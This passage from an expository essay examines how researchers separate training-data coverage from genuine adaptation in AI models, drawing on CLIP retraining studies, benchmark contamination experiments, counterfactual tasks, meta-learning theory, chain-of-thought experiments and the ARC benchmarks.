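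One of Lin and colleagues' results also suggests that missing data isn't the whole cause. When they asked the models to reason step by step, accuracy on the hard set rose by about 10% for Google's Gemini and two open models. A prompt adds nothing to the training data, so part of the original loss in accuracy must have come from how these models used what they had already learned.

### Removing similar images and retraining

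Researchers can measure the effect of coverage more directly if they can retrain the model. The best-known experiments of this kind used CLIP, which learns from captioned images and classifies an image by choosing the description that fits it best. The public version was trained on LAION-400M, a collection of about 400 million captioned images from the web. It does unusually well on ImageNet-Sketch, a set of drawings of the kinds of object in ImageNet.

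The drawings in ImageNet-Sketch are out-of-distribution for a model trained on ImageNet's photographs, but a CLIP model trained on LAION has had many drawings in its training data. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023), in *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, found that 3.1% of ImageNet-Sketch images have near duplicates in LAION, while only 0.04% have them in ImageNet's training set. CLIP correctly classified 35% of the drawings that had no close match in LAION and up to 69% of those with duplicates there.

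That difference doesn't prove that the duplicates helped, because a drawing that appears on many websites may also be especially clear and so easy to classify anyway. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore retrained CLIP without the similar images.

"Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?" tested whether CLIP recognises drawings because its training data contains close matches. For each drawing in ImageNet-Sketch, the researchers found the closest image in ImageNet's training set, then deleted every LAION image that was closer to the drawing than that. This removed about 8.3 million of roughly 200 million images. CLIP trained on the remaining images scored 44.8% on ImageNet-Sketch, down from 50.2%. Based on the usual relationship between accuracy on photographs and accuracy on drawings, a model trained on ImageNet would be expected to score about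 14%. The researchers concluded that close matches explain only a small part of CLIP's success.

A second study, *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024), removed a whole visual style from the training data. The researchers labelled 19,000 random web images by hand as natural images, renditions or ambiguous. Natural images are mostly photographs, while renditions include drawings, paintings and graphics with flat or simplified textures. The researchers trained classifiers on most of these labels, then kept only the images from a much larger set that the classifiers sorted with high confidence, which gave them 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions.

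They then trained CLIP on sets of 57 million images, with and without renditions, and tested it on several collections from which they had removed images of the wrong style. The table gives the average accuracy.

| Training images | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| 57 million natural images | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| 44 million natural images and 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| 57 million random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |

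Replacing 13 million natural images in the training set with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and barely changed accuracy on natural images. The training sets were the same size, so the quantity of data can't explain the difference. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also compared training sets of natural images with equally large random samples, at sizes from 4 million to 57 million images. On most rendition tests, CLIP trained without renditions consistently reached about 40% of the accuracy it had when trained on the random sample.

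The two studies seem to reach opposite conclusions because they removed different images. At least 6.4% of the images left after the 2023 deletions were renditions. When the researchers deleted the closest matches to a drawing of a dog, drawings of cats and chairs remained, along with less similar drawings of dogs. CLIP could still learn how drawings differ from photographs and combine that with what it had learned about dogs from photographs. The 2023 test is therefore closer to a test of recombination, while the 2024 test requires extrapolation to a new style.

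The results are compatible. Close matches to individual drawings contributed little to CLIP's accuracy, but the presence of the style contributed a great deal. (The percentages from the two studies aren't directly comparable, because the test sets and the amounts of training data differ.)

CLIP also learned something about renditions from natural images. An accuracy of 17.8% is far above guessing, and models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. CLIP therefore has some ability to cope with a new style, though the 2024 study shows that earlier claims overestimated it.

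The result of an experiment like this depends on which data researchers count as "similar". In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues considered removing every sketch but doubted that anyone could define one precisely, since a photograph might include a tattoo, for example. The 2024 study dealt with this by using texture as the main criterion. It would be harder to agree on what counts as "every text that teaches this kind of reasoning". The computing power required is another obstacle, because each version of CLIP took several days to train, and today's largest language models require far more computation.

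### Adding lookalikes

Adding data similar to the test is easier than removing it. Spiesberger and colleagues split MuSR into two halves and fine-tuned Olmo 3 on material based on only one of them. If the fine-tuning helped only with the items in that half, accuracy on the other half should not have changed.

| Material for fine-tuning | Half used for training | Other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.0% (both halves together) | 66.0% (both halves together) |
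| Exact copies | 87.9% | 87.3% |
| Newly generated semantic duplicates | 85.8% | 86.2% |

Accuracy on the half left out of training rose by about 20 points. Training on the texts in Olmo's data whose embeddings were most similar to MuSR's, none of which were duplicates, left accuracy between 65% and 69%. Texts on similar topics were therefore not enough to produce the gain.

Spiesberger and colleagues call this pattern shallow generalisation, meaning that the improvement extends to new items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. There is less support for the claim that it doesn't extend to related benchmarks. For MuSR, the related benchmark was TrueDetective, a set of difficult mystery puzzles, on which accuracy stayed at about 28%. Guessing scores about 24%, so the test may have been too hard to show an improvement.

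The effect of semantic duplicates also differed between benchmarks. Duplicates of half of MBPP raised accuracy on the other half from 46.4% to 53.6%. They raised accuracy even more on HumanEval, a different set of programming problems, from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the gain extended beyond MBPP. For ZebraLogic, duplicates that combined three kinds of alteration reduced accuracy from 36.9% to about 28%.

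These experiments trained models only on duplicates and worked solutions, which are much less concentrated in ordinary training data. Spiesberger and colleagues therefore also mixed duplicates into general training data, at four duplicates of each chosen item per 10,000 examples, which they estimate to be a natural rate. Three models trained on this mixture scored 10 to 11 points higher than versions trained on clean data, even on MuSR puzzles that had no duplicates in the mixture.

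This test is more realistic, but the share of examples resembling the benchmark was still fairly high, at 5%, because the mixture contained duplicates of 125 puzzles at once. For Olmo 3, part of the difference also arose because the version trained on clean data got worse between the fifth and tenth passes through the data, falling from 57.4% to 51.0%.

### Changing the rules

Evaluators who can't search the training data or retrain the model can change the task instead. In *Reasoning or Reciting?*, Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) took 11 tasks that language models did well and changed a rule in each, but kept the general method the same. One task asked models to evaluate programs in an invented version of Python that counts positions in a list from 1 instead of 0. Another asked whether chess openings were legal after the knights and bishops had swapped places.

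Their arithmetic task shows how this works. Models added two-digit numbers in base 10 and in other bases, including base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8. In base 9, the "1" in "10" stands for one nine. To add 46 and 35 in base 9:

1. In the right-hand column, 6 + 5 is eleven, which is one nine and two left over. Write 2 and carry 1.
2. In the left-hand column, 4 + 3 + 1 is eight. Write 8.

The answer is 82, while the same digits in base 10 give 81, so a model that recites ordinary addition gets it wrong. But 21 + 34 is 55 in both bases. The answers are the same whenever no column adds up to nine or more. This is true of about 24% of two-digit sums in base 9, so a model that ignored the change of base would still get about that share right if evaluators picked sums at random.

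A model might also fail because it hasn't understood the instruction. To detect this, Wu and colleagues added a simpler question whose answer differs under the two rules. For base 9, they asked which number comes after a given one. After 28 comes 30, because base 9 has no digit 9. If a model can answer such questions but can't add, it has probably understood the new base but has trouble with the addition.

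Wu and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude and PaLM-2 on tasks whose usual rules had been altered. On most of these tasks, the models did better than chance but substantially and consistently worse than on the originals. Wu and colleagues conclude that the models had some general ability but also relied on procedures specific to the usual rules. The results are now mainly of historical interest, because these models date from 2023 or earlier.

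We can infer reliance on recall from a drop in accuracy only if the two versions are equally hard. Wu and colleagues chose bases with difficulty in mind, but a person who has practised only base 10 would also be slower and make more mistakes in base 9. That person still has a general method for adding but is less fluent at using it in base 9, and a language model's score could fall for the same reason.

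Success also doesn't prove that the rule was new to the model. Wu and colleagues say they didn't try to find rules absent from the training data. They included bases 8 and 16, which are common in computing, to compare them with the rarer bases 9 and 11. Any altered rule also becomes more familiar once researchers publish it, and a developer can generate millions of sums for training in base 9 as easily as in base 10.

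### The dispute over altered alphabets

A longer argument about altered rules concerns analogies between strings of letters. If "abc" changes to "abd", the usual answer for "ijk" is "ijl", because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. Webb, Holyoak and Lu reported in 2023 that large language models could solve a wide range of text-based analogies without examples.

*Response* (2023) objected that GPT-3 might have been repeating material from its training data. The paper tested the model with an invented alphabet and with sequences that moved two letters at a time, both of which were less likely to appear in that data. It also gave the problems to people, to confirm that the problems were fair rather than to rank GPT-3 against humans.

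Suppose an alphabet begins m, t, a, q, z, f, k. If "mta" changes to "mtq", then "qzf" should change to "qzk". A model that relies on recall of the ordinary alphabet would answer "qzg", a recognisable mistake like the one in the base 9 example.

Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2024) replied to this kind of criticism in *Evidence from counterfactual tasks supports emergent analogical reasoning in large language models*. They argued that critics had misunderstood some of the original test materials, and presented evidence that language models could solve the altered problems too.

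The dispute is partly about what a failure would show. A model may fail because it doesn't see that "mta" and "qzf" call for the same change, or because it understands the analogy but loses its place in an unfamiliar alphabet. To move two places along from z, the model has to find z in the list and count forward to k, which is a separate skill from reasoning about the analogy.

Small errors in such a skill add up. If a model finds the right position 95% of the time and a problem requires four separate searches, it will get all four right only about 81% of the time (0.95⁴). Its accuracy could fall by almost 20 points even if its reasoning about the analogy is sound.

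Lewis and Mitchell, who are on the critical side of this dispute, adopted the comprehension checks of Wu and colleagues in a later study, *Evaluating the Robustness of Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2024). They gave the GPT models a rearranged alphabet and asked which letters come just before and after a given letter. These checks can show whether a model can follow the new order, but they are less informative about problems that require several steps, because a model may reliably identify adjacent letters and still miscount over a longer distance.

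A stronger check would remove the need to count. Evaluators could number the letters in the prompt, or let the model run a program that looks up their positions. If accuracy recovered, the original problem was probably counting. If the model still gave wrong answers, it more likely misunderstood the analogy. But an agent that has to work without such help also needs to count, so the original failure is still relevant to predicting how it will perform.

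### Altering the wording

A smaller alteration changes the text of a question but not its rules or its answer. For example, Suresh and colleagues put typing errors into MMLU questions. GPT-4o mini's accuracy fell from 82.1% to 74.9% with errors in 5% of the words, and to 68.8% with errors in 75%.

GPT-5-thinking-nano, a small reasoning model, also lost accuracy, although most of its reasoning traces suggested that it had noticed the mistakes. So it could detect the change without fully compensating for it, like some of the Angry Birds agents. This result is evidence about robustness to damaged text and doesn't show how a reasoning model would cope with a new rule. A misspelt word can also hide information needed to answer the question, so part of the loss might occur however the model was trained.

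### Questions written after the cutoff

Another way to rule out copies is to use questions written after the model's training cutoff, the date of the newest material in its training data. The model can't have trained on the text of a question that didn't exist yet. But if it does worse on new questions than on old ones, the new ones may be harder.

A second model can help to separate these explanations. Suppose a model scores 80% on old questions and 65% on questions written after its cutoff. Another model, whose cutoff is earlier than both sets, scores 70% and 62%. It can't have trained on either set, so its loss of 8 points suggests that the new questions are harder. That leaves 7 of the first model's 15 points for earlier exposure to explain. (This assumes that the extra difficulty affects both models equally, and these numbers are invented.)

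Equal scores on old and new questions are weak evidence against contamination, because contamination can raise both. In the MuSR experiment, training Olmo 3 on exact copies of half the puzzles raised its scores on both halves by more than 20 points, to 87.9% on the copied half and 87.3% on the other. An evaluator who treated the other half as new questions would find a gap of 0.6 points and might wrongly conclude that contamination had little effect.

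A cutoff date therefore rules out copies of the question but not practice on questions of the same type. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend benchmarks that developers keep refreshing, because new items are harder to duplicate. They also recommend reporting results on a second benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If a model improves on the first benchmark but not the second, its progress probably came from practice on the first benchmark's type of question.

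## When adapting is itself learned from many tasks

Practice on one type of problem can also teach a system how to adapt to the next problem of that type. An agent that has trained in rooms with hundreds of door mechanisms can adapt in a new room, but its training supplied both the habit of searching and the list of things to try. Training coverage and adaptation then both explain its success, and the important question is how far beyond the training tasks its learned way of adapting still works.

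Researchers call this meta-learning, or learning to learn. In one form, the network has a memory, and developers train it on a long series of tasks without telling it which one it is facing. Training adjusts the weights slowly, over many thousands of attempts. During the test, the weights stay fixed and the network learns in context, which can take just a few steps.

### Inferring the task

Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, worked out what this training should produce if it succeeds completely. The simplest case is a network that predicts a sequence of observations. For each training sequence, the developers draw a task at random, the task generates the observations, and the network pays a penalty for poor predictions. Since it doesn't know the task, it does best on average if it takes every possible task into account:

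prediction = sum over tasks of P(task | history) × (prediction if that were the task)

P(task | history) is proportional to P(history | task) × P(task)

The second line is Bayes' rule. P(task) is the prior, which here is how often the task came up in training. P(task | history) is the posterior, the task's probability given the observations so far. The network learns to approximate the results of these formulas, without being programmed with them, because any other predictions would have a higher average penalty.

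Ortega and colleagues trained a small network to predict tosses of coins with unknown biases, in sequences of ten. If every bias is equally likely beforehand, the ideal probability of heads on the next toss is (heads so far + 1) / (tosses so far + 2), or 4/5 after three heads in a row. Only the counts matter, so heads-tails and tails-heads should leave the network in the same state. When the researchers plotted its memory states, the pattern closely resembled the grid of counts that the theory predicts.

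An agent that chooses actions also has to decide when to explore. The ideal agent considers both an action's expected reward and the value of what it will reveal. In *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020) compared trained agents with ideal ones on prediction tasks and on bandit tasks, in which an agent chooses repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the ideal ones, and their internal computations had a similar structure. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) notes that experiments have also found near-ideal behaviour in transformers, the type of network behind most language models.

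### Two kinds of room

Suppose the grid-world agent that meets a dead key was trained in key rooms 90% of the time and ball rooms 10% of the time. In a key room, the key opens the door on 80% of attempts, because doors sometimes jam, and the ball does nothing. In a ball room, the ball always opens the door and the key never does. The two kinds of room look the same.

If the key fails once, the agent should compare 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 for a key room with 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 for a ball room. The probability of a key room is 0.18 / 0.28, or about 64%.

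| Failed attempts with the key | Probability of a key room | Chance the key works next | Chance the ball works next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 72% | 10% |
| 1 | 64% | 51% | 36% |
| 2 | 26% | 21% | 74% |

To open the door in as few attempts as possible, an agent should therefore try the key twice and then the ball. Switching to the ball is adaptation as defined earlier, because the agent changes its behaviour in response to what it has just observed, with no change to its weights. The switch is also coverage, because ball rooms made up a tenth of the agent's training.

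Suppose the agent is now in a room where the door opens only after the agent has stood still for ten steps. Its training included no such rooms, so their prior probability is zero. The key fails twice and then the ball fails. The ball always works in a ball room, so the ideal agent becomes certain that it is in a key room. It goes back to the key and toggles the door indefinitely. Each new failure is improbable in a key room, but the agent remains certain because every other hypothesis has probability zero.

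Even a very small prior on standing still would have prevented this. If, of every 1,000 training rooms, 1 had opened when the agent stood still and 99 had opened with the ball, the probability that standing still opens the room would reach 78% after five failures with the key and one with the ball.

Ortega and colleagues give a general bound that has the same property. Over t predictions, the average extra loss from not knowing the task is at most

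log(1 / P(true task)) / t

(This version restores a minus sign missing from the printed formula.) With logarithms to base 2, the bound is 1 bit in total for a task that made up half of training and about 20 bits for one that made up a millionth. When the prior is zero, the bound is infinite and guarantees nothing. Ortega and colleagues state that their analysis assumes the true task is one of those the system considers. They list generalisation outside the training distribution as an open problem.

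A real network only approximates this ideal, and its response to situations unlike its training examples depends on how it happens to generalise. Only by experiment can we find out whether it would toggle the door forever or do something better than the ideal agent would.

### How many tasks are enough

In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment in which both the training tasks and the ideal answers were known exactly. Each task was a list of eight coefficients. An input was eight random numbers, and the output was the sum of each number times its coefficient, plus noise. A transformer was given up to 16 examples from one task and had to predict each output from its input and the examples before it.

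They drew a fixed number of tasks from a Gaussian (bell-curve) distribution, trained the transformer only on those tasks, then tested it on new tasks from the same distribution. They compared its predictions with those of two ideal predictors. The first, the list predictor, applies Bayes' rule assuming that the training tasks are the only possible ones. The second, ridge regression, is a standard statistical method that is ideal if the task could be any draw from the Gaussian.

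A version with one coefficient shows how differently the two predictors behave. The list contains only the coefficients 1 and 3, but the true coefficient is 2.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, every example has an input of 1 and an output of exactly 2.4. Both predictors still assume the same noise as in the experiment.

| Examples seen | List predictor's estimate | Ridge regression's estimate |
|---|---|---|
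| 0 | 2.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 2.92 | 1.92 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 2.13 |
| 16 | 3.00 | 2.36 |

The list predictor gets worse with more examples. It starts with the average of its two tasks and soon puts almost all its weight on the nearer one, which is the wrong task.

With up to about 64 training tasks, the transformers behaved like the list predictor, nearly perfect on the tasks they had trained on and poor on new ones. With more tasks they behaved more like ridge regression, and at around 32,000 they solved new tasks about as well as ridge regression. Every run in this comparison used 128 million training sequences, so only the variety of tasks differed.

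Raventós and colleagues also found a threshold between 16,384 and 32,768 tasks. More training on the same tasks made the transformer more like the list predictor below this threshold and more like ridge regression above it, even though the list predictor had the lower training loss. The transformer solved new tasks because it fell slightly short of minimising its training loss. This contradicts the simple account in which the network's prior is just the list of training tasks.

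The results also count against an explanation based only on dense sampling. The number of tasks needed to fill the space evenly grows exponentially with the number of coefficients, but the threshold rose only from roughly 2^14 tasks to 2^15 and 2^16 as the number of coefficients increased from 8 to 16 and then 32. The transformer also did better on new tasks than a version of the list predictor that allowed for tasks close to those on the list.

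The threshold depends on the network as well as the data. For a smaller transformer, the threshold was between 2,048 and 4,096 tasks, and making that transformer deeper or wider raised it. A penalty on large weights lowered the threshold but made predictions worse. We can't apply this study's figure of 32,000 tasks to language models, for which there is no agreed way to count tasks. Li and colleagues describe the evaluation of diversity in agents' training environments as under-researched.

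Raventós and colleagues call the new tasks "fundamentally new". The transformer trained on none of them, so they are outside the support of the training distribution. But they come from the same Gaussian as the training tasks, and all are linear. The result resembles the one from CoinRun, where agents trained on enough levels could play new levels from the same generator, except that here the model also has to learn something from each new test.

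### Outside the trained families

In *Pretraining Data Mixtures Enable Narrow Model Selection Capabilities in Transformer Models*, Yadlowsky, Doshi and Tripuraneni (2023) tested the effect of changing the type of function. They trained transformers with 9.5 million parameters on about a billion sequences of inputs and outputs, using one family of functions for some models and a mixture of two for others.

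The models were good at identifying which training family a task came from. One mixture combined two families of linear functions, one in which all 20 inputs mattered and one in which only 2 did. After 16 examples, a model trained on the mixture did about as well on each family as a model trained only on that family. A model trained on only one family did badly on the other, although both are linear.

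Yadlowsky and colleagues then trained a model on straight lines and waves and tested it on weighted sums of the two, such as a wave that climbs along a slope. The model could choose between a line and a wave but couldn't add them together. Its predictions were reasonable when either the line or the wave dominated the sum, but when both contributed substantially, they were erratic and did not follow the examples.

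They also varied the frequency of the waves. The average frequency in training was 1, and only about 100 of the billion sequences would contain a frequency below 0.01 or above 5. The model still worked on fairly uncommon frequencies but failed at the extremes. This is weaker evidence than the results for sums, because a rapid wave can also be harder to identify from the same number of points.

These failures are consistent with the successes that Raventós and colleagues found. They varied the coefficients thousands of times in training and then tested the model on new ones. The training data for Yadlowsky and colleagues' model included no combinations of a line and a wave, so the model had no examples from which to learn that functions can be added. A model trained on sums of many other pairs of functions might have done better, though the experiment didn't test this. Both studies used small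 models and sequences of numbers, and Yadlowsky and colleagues leave open how far the findings apply to language.

### Written reasoning under a controlled shift

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Reasoning of LLMs a Mirage?*, Zhao, Tan and colleagues (2025) moved closer to language by studying models that write out intermediate steps before an answer, which is called chain-of-thought reasoning. They trained models from scratch on strings of letters, so they knew everything the models had seen. They used two operations on the strings. "Rotate" replaces each letter with the one 13 places further along the alphabet, and "shift" moves the first letter to the end.

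Each problem names two operations to apply in order. For the string BIRD, "shift, then shift" gives the intermediate step IRDB and the answer RDBI. The table shows how often the model got both the steps and the answer exactly right.

| Training | Test | Fully correct |
|---|---|---|
| The same combinations as in the test | Familiar combinations | 100% |
| Rotate-rotate, rotate-shift and shift-rotate | Shift-shift | 0.01% |
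| Rotate-rotate | Rotate-shift | 0% |
| Rotate-rotate | Shift-shift | 0% |

The second row is the most informative, because the model had used both operations in training. It wrote the right intermediate step every time but almost always got the answer wrong. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the model following the most similar combination it had seen. Every training problem that began with a shift continued with a rotation, so no example contradicted the rule "after a shift, rotate." A model that had learned this rule would write IRDB and then VEQO. The agents that ran past the coin in CoinRun had a similar problem, since "go right" had always earned the reward.

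In another test, models trained only on "rotate, then shift" had to do "shift, then rotate". They got every answer right even though every intermediate step was wrong. The two operations give the same result in either order, so the models could follow the old procedure and still produce the right string. Scoring only the answers would have shown perfect generalisation.

When Zhao and colleagues trained the models further, drawing about 0.015% of the data from the unseen combinations was generally enough for the models to learn them quickly. Models trained on strings of four letters also failed on strings of three or five, and tended to add or drop letters to reach the familiar length.

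Zhao and colleagues conclude that chain-of-thought reasoning is a "brittle mirage" outside the training distribution. They support this with a theorem that the test loss is at most the training loss plus a term that grows with the difference between the training and test distributions. But like the bound that Ben-David and colleagues proved, this is only an upper limit, so it can't show that a model will fail.

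In *Is chain-of-thought AI reasoning a mirage?*, the software engineer Sean Goedecke objects to an earlier version of the paper. He argues that a model with about 600,000 parameters is too small to support any conclusions about reasoning models. He adds that applying listed operations in order is computation rather than reasoning, because the model never has to choose between approaches or go back after a mistake, and that the paper doesn't compare the model with people, who also reason badly outside their own fields.

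The revised paper partly answers the objection about size. Zhao and colleagues report similar patterns in models of up to 3 billion parameters trained from scratch, and in fine-tuned versions of two general language models with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Goedecke's point about the task still stands, and I think the small number of tasks is an even bigger limitation. The main experiments use two operations and at most three training combinations. The transformers that Raventós and colleagues trained also behaved as if no other tasks existed when they were trained on a few dozen, but not when the training tasks were diverse enough. Testing larger models doesn't show whether training on more combinations would have the same effect here.

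### A robot hand and hidden physics

These ideas are useful in robotics, where training on a real robot is slow and a simulator never matches reality exactly. Domain randomisation varies simulator properties such as friction or the weight of an object. Each setting is in effect a separate task, and the robot has to cope without being told the setting.

A policy can handle differences between tasks by using one compromise action or by adapting to each task. Imagine a simulator in which half the cubes need a grip of 2 units and half need 6, with a penalty equal to the square of the error. A policy without memory does best by always using a grip of 4, which gives a penalty of 4 per attempt and 40 over ten attempts with the same cube. A policy with memory can also start at 4, detect whether the cube slips, and use the right grip for the other nine attempts, for a total penalty of 4.

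If a real cube needs a grip of 4, the policy without memory will hold it perfectly. Success on the real robot therefore doesn't show that the policy adapted, because it may have learned a compromise grip that happened to suit that cube.

In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand* (Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues, 2019), OpenAI researchers trained a control system for a five-fingered hand entirely in simulation, then used it to solve the puzzle with a real hand. Their algorithm, automatic domain randomisation, generated simulated environments of steadily increasing difficulty. The physical world was the held-out case, but the researchers had designed the simulations specifically to prepare the system for the change from simulation to reality.

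Akkaya and colleagues report "clear signs of emergent meta-learning at test time" in control policies with memory. These signs of change within an episode are better evidence of adaptation than the solved cube, because a policy that keeps nothing from earlier steps can't learn during an episode. But the policies are still adapting to the kinds of physical properties that training varied. We can't infer from success with the cube how the hand would cope with a different kind of change, such as a puzzle whose faces turn in an unfamiliar way.

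### AdA and the missing tool

DeepMind's AdA, an agent trained in a large space of simulated tasks called XLand, faced tasks that were new in a stronger sense. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a test on 30 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand and kept out of training. AdA had up to 13 trials per task, and human players took the same test.

Both AdA and the people scored higher on their last trial when they had more trials. This is direct evidence that their behaviour changed during the test, which a single score on a held-out task can't provide. An agent with fixed behaviour would do about as well on its last trial as on its first, apart from luck.

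The improvement doesn't show how far the tasks were from AdA's training. The held-out tasks still took place in XLand, and an agent can improve over several trials just by finding out which familiar type of task it faces. The agent in the key and ball rooms does this after two failures. The main comparison also uses the median score over the 30 tasks, which can rise even if AdA makes no progress on as many as 14 of them.

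In Spacer Tool, one of the tasks AdA failed, the player has to use one object to move another. People could solve it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so we would expect this failure if AdA's ability to adapt depended on what its training covered. But this is only one task, and AdA may have found it hard for some other reason. People had presumably used objects as tools all their lives, so the task was less novel to them.

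### New skills or new combinations

Reinforcement learning on a language model raises a similar issue. The model starts with whatever it learned in pretraining, and further training rewards its successful attempts. If it then solves problems it used to fail, it may have acquired a new skill or become better at choosing and combining skills it already had.

A model's success rate can rise after reinforcement learning even if the model has gained no new ability. Suppose it solves a problem on 2% of attempts before training and 80% afterwards. Given 200 attempts, the original model would have had a 98% chance of solving the problem at least once. Training made an existing behaviour more common, which is useful but isn't evidence of a new ability. Evaluators can check for this by giving the original model many attempts at each problem, provided the answers are hard to guess. With four answer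 options, almost any model would be right at least once in 200 attempts.

Even if the original model is never seen to succeed, its success rate may be tiny rather than zero. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen successes that occur, and a behaviour with a one-in-a-billion chance per attempt will probably never appear in a million attempts. The calculation is similar to the one for the prior in the grid world.

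Combining steps offers a way around this. If a model gets each step of a five-step problem right 10% of the time, it solves the whole problem once in 100,000 attempts. If practice on shorter problems raises its accuracy on each step to 95%, it solves the whole problem 77% of the time (0.95^5). The model has learned no new steps, but it now usually solves a problem that it almost never solved before. Whether to call this a new skill is partly a matter of definition. A more useful measure of adaptability is whether the model can also combine steps that it never practised together.

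The letter experiments show that a model can have learned every part and still fail at this. Zhao and colleagues report that Sun and colleagues (2025) found something similar in mathematics, where language models failed to integrate or adapt learned skills on novel problems. The transfer from Sokoban to simulated science, described earlier, was more successful, but it is at least as consistent with recombination as with a new skill.

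Su, Potapczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Epiplexity Guided Data Selection and Generation for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, examined the related idea that some pretraining data help a model learn reusable parts that are useful for many later tasks. Epiplexity measures how much structure a model with limited computing power can extract from data. It is low for repetitive text, which has little structure to learn, and for random noise, which has none. Su and colleagues estimated it from how much and for how long a model's loss falls during training.

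They trained a separate small model on each of five collections of text and found a correlation of 0.88 between epiplexity and accuracy on seven other tasks. With only five data points, the result is borderline significant (p = 0.05). When Su and colleagues used the measure to choose training data for a model with 1.3 billion parameters, average accuracy was 43.3%, compared with 42.8% for the best existing method and 42.2% with no selection. These small gains are consistent with the models reusing parts of what they learned, but the study doesn't identify which parts.

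A more decisive experiment would control pretraining as well as reinforcement learning. Researchers could pretrain a model on ten operations separately, use reinforcement learning to reward combinations of eight of them, and test combinations of the other two. Success would show that the model had learned how to combine operations in general. If the model succeeded only with the eight, it would have learned particular combinations. To test for a skill absent from pretraining, they could add an eleventh operation that the model was trained on only through reinforcement learning.

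### Observations that separate the explanations

An agent may pass a novel test because its habits happen to fit, because it has worked out which of its training tasks it faces, or because it has learned something that none of those tasks contained. Four observations can help distinguish these explanations.

| Observation | Habits that fit | Choosing among trained tasks | Learning beyond them |
|---|---|---|---|
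| Tasks further from training but equally hard | Success falls once the habits stop fitting | Success falls | Success holds up further out |
| Repeated attempts | No improvement | Improvement on trained types of task | Improvement on untrained types too |
| Results of actions hidden | No loss | Loss | Loss |
| A rule changed midway | Recovery only by luck | Recovery if training included such changes | Recovery even if it didn't |

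Difficulty has to stay the same as distance grows, or a fall in success may only mean that the distant tasks were harder. Raventós and colleagues did this by testing the transformer on tasks between pairs of training tasks, while keeping the overall size of the coefficients fixed. With 32 training tasks, the transformer did worse than ridge regression midway between them, as the list predictor did, but with 32,768 it matched ridge regression all the way across. For language models, evaluators could match tasks by how many people solve them, but they would still need to measure distance from training data they often can't see.

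Evaluators can learn more from an agent's improvement over repeated attempts when they know how much evidence each attempt provides. If a door has 20 equally likely mechanisms and each attempt tests one, an agent with no other clues will need 10.5 attempts on average. An agent that averages three attempts over many such doors must have started with some information about them. Its speed would look like excellent adaptation to an evaluator who didn't know how many attempts an agent without that information would need.

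Hiding the results of an agent's actions shows how much its success depends on seeing them. We'd usually expect performance to drop, but in the one-coefficient case, the list predictor estimated 2.0 without any examples and 3.0 with them, which is further from the true value of 2.4. If an agent performs better when feedback is hidden, it may be forcing an unfamiliar task into a familiar category.

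Changing a rule midway tests whether the agent can give up a conclusion it has already reached. Suppose the grid world has several doors in a row, and the key opens the first one. An ideal agent trained only in rooms where the mechanism never changed is now certain that it's in a key room, because the key never works in a ball room. If the ball becomes the only thing that opens the next door, the agent will never try it.

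If the mechanism had switched between doors 1% of the time in training, the same agent would try the key three times and then turn to the ball, which by then would have a 56% chance of working. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (2023) studies this sort of training, in which the task can change and the model isn't told which one is current. So recovering from a rule change is strong evidence that an agent can adapt beyond its training tasks only if the rules stayed fixed within each training episode. An evaluator who doesn't know whether they did can still conclude that the agent adapts, but not that it would recover from a kind of change its developers left out of training.

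## The ARC benchmarks as a test case, 2019 to 2026

The ARC benchmarks, first released in 2019, are meant to be tests that a system can pass only by adapting. Under its best settings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra now scores at least 95% on each of the three versions. The scores alone don't show whether it adapts to unfamiliar puzzles or has trained on many similar ones.

### A task and a game

In an ARC-AGI-1 task, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids and has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a grid has at most 30 rows and 30 columns, each cell has one of ten values, and the test-taker gets two attempts.

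In one of the public training tasks, the first grid is always 3 × 3, with some cells in one colour and the rest black. The second grid is 9 × 9. It has a copy of the whole small grid wherever the small grid has a coloured cell, and is black everywhere else. A small grid with 4 coloured cells therefore produces a large one with 16. The next task has a different rule, so knowing this one is little help in solving it.

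An ARC-AGI-3 game has no example pairs or instructions. The player sees a 64 × 64 grid in up to 16 colours and can use some combination of five keys, an undo command and clicks on individual cells. The first level of a game called ka59 has two characters and two target outlines, and the player has to discover that it can switch between the characters. The second level also requires matching shapes and pushing.

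ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* describes how Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 played this game. It finished the first level in 37 actions on the false assumption that a click teleported the active character. On the second level it kept clicking on the targets to "fill" them. It never recovered, and it scored 2.04% for the game. Passing a level therefore doesn't show that a model has understood it, just as correct answers didn't show correct reasoning in the experiments with rotated and shifted letters.

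### The first two versions

Chollet tried to guarantee novelty in ARC-AGI-1 by giving every task its own rule, showing only a few examples of each rule and keeping the test tasks private. A system couldn't memorise the test tasks, and three examples were too few for ordinary statistical learning.

Despite these precautions, the winner of the 2020 competition solved about 20% of the private tasks by search, using a program that tried combinations of hand-written grid operations. Such a program can find a different solution for each task, but only by combining operations that its developers included. By early 2024 the best score was still only about 34%, according to *ARC-AGI-2* (2025), although language models had grown more than 10,000-fold since 2020.

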